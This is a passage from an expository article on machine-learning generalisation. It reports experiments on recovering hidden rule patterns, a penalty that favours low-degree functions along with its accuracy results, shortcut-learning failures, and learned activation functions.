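Training did not always find the answer, even when it was determined. Only 8 of 80 runs succeeded within 50 epochs. With 220 epochs, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on patterns that had failed at first. Accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible ones passed about 85%. Gray attributes this to earlier predictions being too noisy for a wrong hidden value to cause detectable errors later.

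A second rule depends on five cells, which gives 32 patterns, and Gray hid eight of them. All 10 runs succeeded when the network passed on its predicted probabilities, but only one succeeded when it first rounded them to 0 or 1, which makes the gradient less accurate. With single-step training, no run succeeded, and average accuracy was 63.1%, about the same as a constant guess.

These networks did not need to be told which inputs mattered or what symmetry the rule had. But the method needs a process that applies the same rule repeatedly, and correct values for the later results. A table of isolated inputs and outputs, like those for f₁, f₂ and f₃, provides neither.

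### When a lower degree helps

Some methods push in the opposite direction, toward simpler functions. The measure of simplicity that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2026 can also serve as a training penalty. Along the line between two training examples, they fit the network's output with a weighted sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree. If c_k is the weight on the polynomial of degree k, the effective degree is

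Σ k·|c_k|.

The penalty is the average effective degree over many pairs of examples. Its results are mostly good:

| Model and test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 images | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| Larger vision Transformer, ImageNet images | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP model, ImageNet | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Same CLIP model, average of five altered versions of the test | 53.7% | 55.3% |
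| BERT language model, sentence-pair task (RTE) | 70.3% | 71.1% |

The gain on the language task is smaller than the variation between runs. The penalty also improved performance on unseen levels of four video games. It can roughly double the computation needed for training.

A preference for low degree suits these tasks because new inputs tend to lie near the training inputs, where rapid changes in the output are more likely to be errors than part of the rule. The benefit on CIFAR-10 disappeared when Zhang and colleagues computed the penalty between random images instead of real ones.

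When the target is x₁x₂ and (−1,−1) is unseen, the same penalty would favour the wrong function, x₁+x₂−1. On the line from (1,−1) to (−1,1), the inputs are (t,−t), so x₁x₂ equals −t² and has effective degree 1, while x₁+x₂−1 is always −1 and has effective degree 0. The two functions agree on the lines between the other pairs of seen inputs.

Zhang and colleagues report a similar failure. They joined images of handwritten digits, 0 or 1, to photographs of cars or trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. Networks trained with and without the penalty both relied on the digits. When the researchers randomized the digits in the test images, both networks scored about 48%, no better than guessing. Nothing in the training data favoured the photographs, and a preference for simplicity favoured the digits.

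In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and Jiang (2025) adapted the preference for simple functions to each task by learning the network's activation function. For image tasks, the best activations were nearly identical to ReLU and a common smooth variant. Activations that favoured more complex functions did better on tabular data, regression, tasks with misleading shortcuts and some arithmetic tasks. Changing the activation could affect what is learned on unseen inputs because, in the random-feature calculations, the activation sets the penalty on each degree. But all interpolators score equally well on the seen domain, so choosing an activation by its performance requires examples from outside it.
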